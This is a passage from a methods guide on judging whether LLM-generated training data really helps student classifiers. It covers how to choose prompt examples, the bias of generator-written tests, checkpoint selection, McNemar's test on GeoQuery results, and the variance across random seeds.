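| 500 | 0.074 | 0.059 | 0.079 | 0.047 |
| 1,000 | 0.184 | 0.147 | 0.200 | 0.134 |
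| 2,000 | 0.394 | 0.382 | 0.380 | 0.262 |
| 5,000 | 0.597 | 0.596 | 0.521 | 0.560 |

CIEGAD scored highest with up to 1,000 examples, but its lead was smaller than the standard deviation between training runs. Paraphrases did worse than both cheap methods at every size. The low-data results are also hard to interpret because the students had barely learned the task. With 500 real and 500 added examples in batches of 32, three passes through the data are fewer than 100 updates. A student with so little data would normally train for much longer.

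A better generator might change the result too. The language models had only 8 billion parameters. Replacing Llama 3.1 with Qwen3 raised CIEGAD's score on the 28 emotions from 0.229 to 0.281, close to the 0.292 from repetition. Inoshita, like Cegin and colleagues, tested only on data from the same sources as the training sets.

### Choosing the examples in the prompt

Many prompts for generators include a few real examples, which a team could choose carefully in the hope of better data. In *Use Random Selection for Now*, Cegin, Pecher and colleagues (2024) compared eight ways of choosing them with two baselines, random choice and no examples. Three generators wrote or paraphrased examples for seven datasets, starting from 20 seeds per category. Using three random samples of seeds for each generator and dataset gave 63 cases. In each case, the researchers trained RoBERTa ten times per method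 and tested it on in-distribution and OOD data. The OOD data usually came from another dataset for the same task, such as Yelp reviews for a student trained on tweets.

On in-distribution data, random choice was best in 20 of the 63 cases. The most successful alternative, choosing examples similar to the seed, was best in 16, and it significantly beat the better baseline in only nine of those. If all ten options were equally good, each would be best in about six cases by chance.

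Random choice was best in just six cases on out-of-distribution data, so it has no special advantage there. The leading method, which has the generator write a batch of examples and then selects dissimilar ones for the next prompt, was best in 14 cases and significantly better than the baselines in six. Some informed method usually came first, but which one varied with the dataset and the seeds, so a team couldn't have known which to pick.

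Giving the generator no real examples was never best in distribution, but it was best in ten of the out-of-distribution cases. Real examples may pull the generator towards their style, which helps on the original test and can hurt on others.

### Tests written by the same generator

A test set written by the generator can contain the same surface cues and mistakes as the training data. Suppose the generator always misreads "the last three years", so its answer key is wrong for the 5% of test questions that contain the phrase. A student that has learned this mistake and answers everything else correctly scores 100%, while a student that answers every question correctly scores 95%.

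*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) describes a related problem, in which a generated test favours the model that wrote it. The evidence for this is mixed. In *Beyond Reactivity* (2025), GPT-5 scored 0.951 and 0.882 at finding relevant information in test data written by two other GPT models, but only 0.564 on data from Claude Sonnet 4. Each set had just 53 samples, and Claude's may have been harder. *DevBench* (2026) used 684 coding problems from each of three generators and found no significant advantage for models from the generator's family. Neither experiment trained a student on the generator's examples. Such training gives the student a much more direct chance to learn patterns specific to the generator.

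Generated tests also tend to be easier. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two reading comprehension datasets. On questions about quantities, o3-mini scored 74.3 on the human-written version and 90.9 on the generated one. On groups of related questions about negation, Llama 3.3 was the best of five models on the human-written version and the worst on the generated one. Judging from the percentages, each version had only about 44 groups, so the exact ranking is uncertain. Checking validity wouldn't have revealed the difference in difficulty, since Gill and colleagues used only generated questions that people had judged valid.

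### Choosing a checkpoint

Researchers save copies of the student, called checkpoints, at different stages of training and then choose one. If they choose the checkpoint that scores highest on the OOD test, that score overstates how well the student handles new inputs, because the highest of several scores is partly due to luck.

With 182 questions and a true accuracy of 54%, the standard error of a score is about 3.7 points. If 20 checkpoints were equally good and made independent errors, the highest score would be about seven points above the true accuracy on average. Checkpoints from one run make many of the same errors, so the real overestimate is smaller. But it can still favour the augmented student if the team tries more checkpoints and settings for that student than for the baseline.

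The choice should instead depend on held-out data from the original source, or on a second OOD dataset that is not used in the final test. Piedboeuf and Langlais normally used validation data to decide when to stop training. In an experiment where they assumed no such data was available, they trained for a random number of passes between 50 and 150.

The number of generated examples should also be chosen without using test accuracy. Cegin and colleagues tried several numbers of variants per seed and kept the most accurate result for each method before comparing them. They appear to have used test accuracy to choose, which would make both methods look better than they are.

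### Whether a loss of 25 questions could be chance

When two students answer the same questions, the questions on which they differ show which student is better. Saparina and Lapata's one-instruction student answered 25 fewer of the 182 GeoQuery questions correctly than the student without augmentation, but they reported only the totals. Suppose it lost 35 correct answers and gained 10:

| | Augmented student right | Augmented student wrong |
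| --- | --- | --- |
| Original student right | 64 | 35 |
| Original student wrong | 10 | 73 |

McNemar's test ignores the 137 questions on which the students agree. If the students were equally good, each of the other 45 would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. The version of the test in *LLMAdBench* (2026) calculates

χ² = (|35 − 10| − 1)² / (35 + 10) = 24² / 45 = 12.8

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. The exact version of the test, explained in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), treats each of the 45 questions as a fair coin flip. A split at least as uneven as 35 to 10, in either direction, would then have a probability of about 0.00025.

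The totals alone are not always enough. A net gain of 11 questions could consist of 13 gained and 2 lost, which has a probability of 0.7%, or of 21 gained and 10 lost, which has a probability of 7%. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) shows that the chance of detecting a difference depends on the size of the difference, the size of the test and how often the two models agree. Researchers should therefore publish the result for each question. For a net loss of 25, the split hardly matters, because the loss would be significant unless the students differed on at least 150 of the 182 questions.

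The test assumes that the questions are independent, which is doubtful for GeoQuery because they all use a single database. Testing on many datasets also makes it more likely that some difference looks significant by chance. *LLMAdBench* corrects for this with the Holm procedure. With four comparisons, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/4, or 1.25%, the next below 0.05/3, and so on until one misses its threshold.

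### Why one training run is not enough

McNemar's test compares two particular students rather than the methods used to train them. Retraining with a different random seed changes details such as the order of the examples, so the new student may get different questions right.

Inoshita's results on a set of questions sorted by type show how misleading a single run can be. These are the macro F1 scores for each random seed:

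| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No augmentation | 0.934 | 0.923 | 0.918 | 0.936 | 0.802 |
| Repeated real texts | 0.957 | 0.964 | 0.951 | 0.961 | 0.958 |

Someone who used only one seed would report a gain of 2.3 points with seed 1 but 15.6 points with seed 5. With enough test questions, both gains could be highly significant by McNemar's test.

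Training on generated data can make results less reliable from run to run. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) found that classifiers trained on a language model's labels predicted less consistently across runs, even when a larger model wrote the labels. Pecher and colleagues trained each student model 20 times, and more runs had accuracy worse than guessing when they fine-tuned on generated data than on human-labelled data.

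A team should also choose new seed examples and generate new data more than once, not just retrain the students. Cegin and colleagues trained ten students on each sample of data, but each significance test compared students whose training data came from a single sample of seeds. A significant result therefore shows that one method worked better with those seeds, and a new sample could favour the other.

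Five runs of each method are a reasonable start, but testing on the same 182 questions five times doesn't give 910 independent questions. Even if all five augmented students beat their counterparts, that isn't quite enough to show that augmentation helps. If the methods were equally good, all five differences would still favor the same method about 6% of the time (2 × (1/2)⁵). The average difference also has to be large compared with the variation between runs.

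### What each pattern of results means

In the table, "up" and "down" mark changes from the unaugmented student that hold across training runs and are too large to be chance. "Same" means the tests were large enough to detect a change that matters but showed none.

| Original test | Perturbations used in training | Held-out perturbations | Independent data | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
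| Same | Same | Any | Any | The student did not learn the intended skill. Check the labels and the difficulty of the examples. |
| Same | Up | Same | Same | The student handles only the changes it practised. |
| Same | Up | Up | Same | It handles altered benchmark questions better, but not questions from new sources. |
| Same or up | Up | Same or up | Down | Augmentation has narrowed the student. Change the instructions or the mix of examples. |
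| Down | Up | Any | Any | The gain has cost existing ability. Try fewer generated examples or give the real ones more weight. |
| Same or up | Up | Up | Up, but no more than with repeated real examples | Longer training explains the gain on independent data, so the generator is unnecessary for it. |
| Same or up | Up | Up | Up, and by more than with repetition or cheap alterations | The student handles new inputs better, at least from sources like those tested. |
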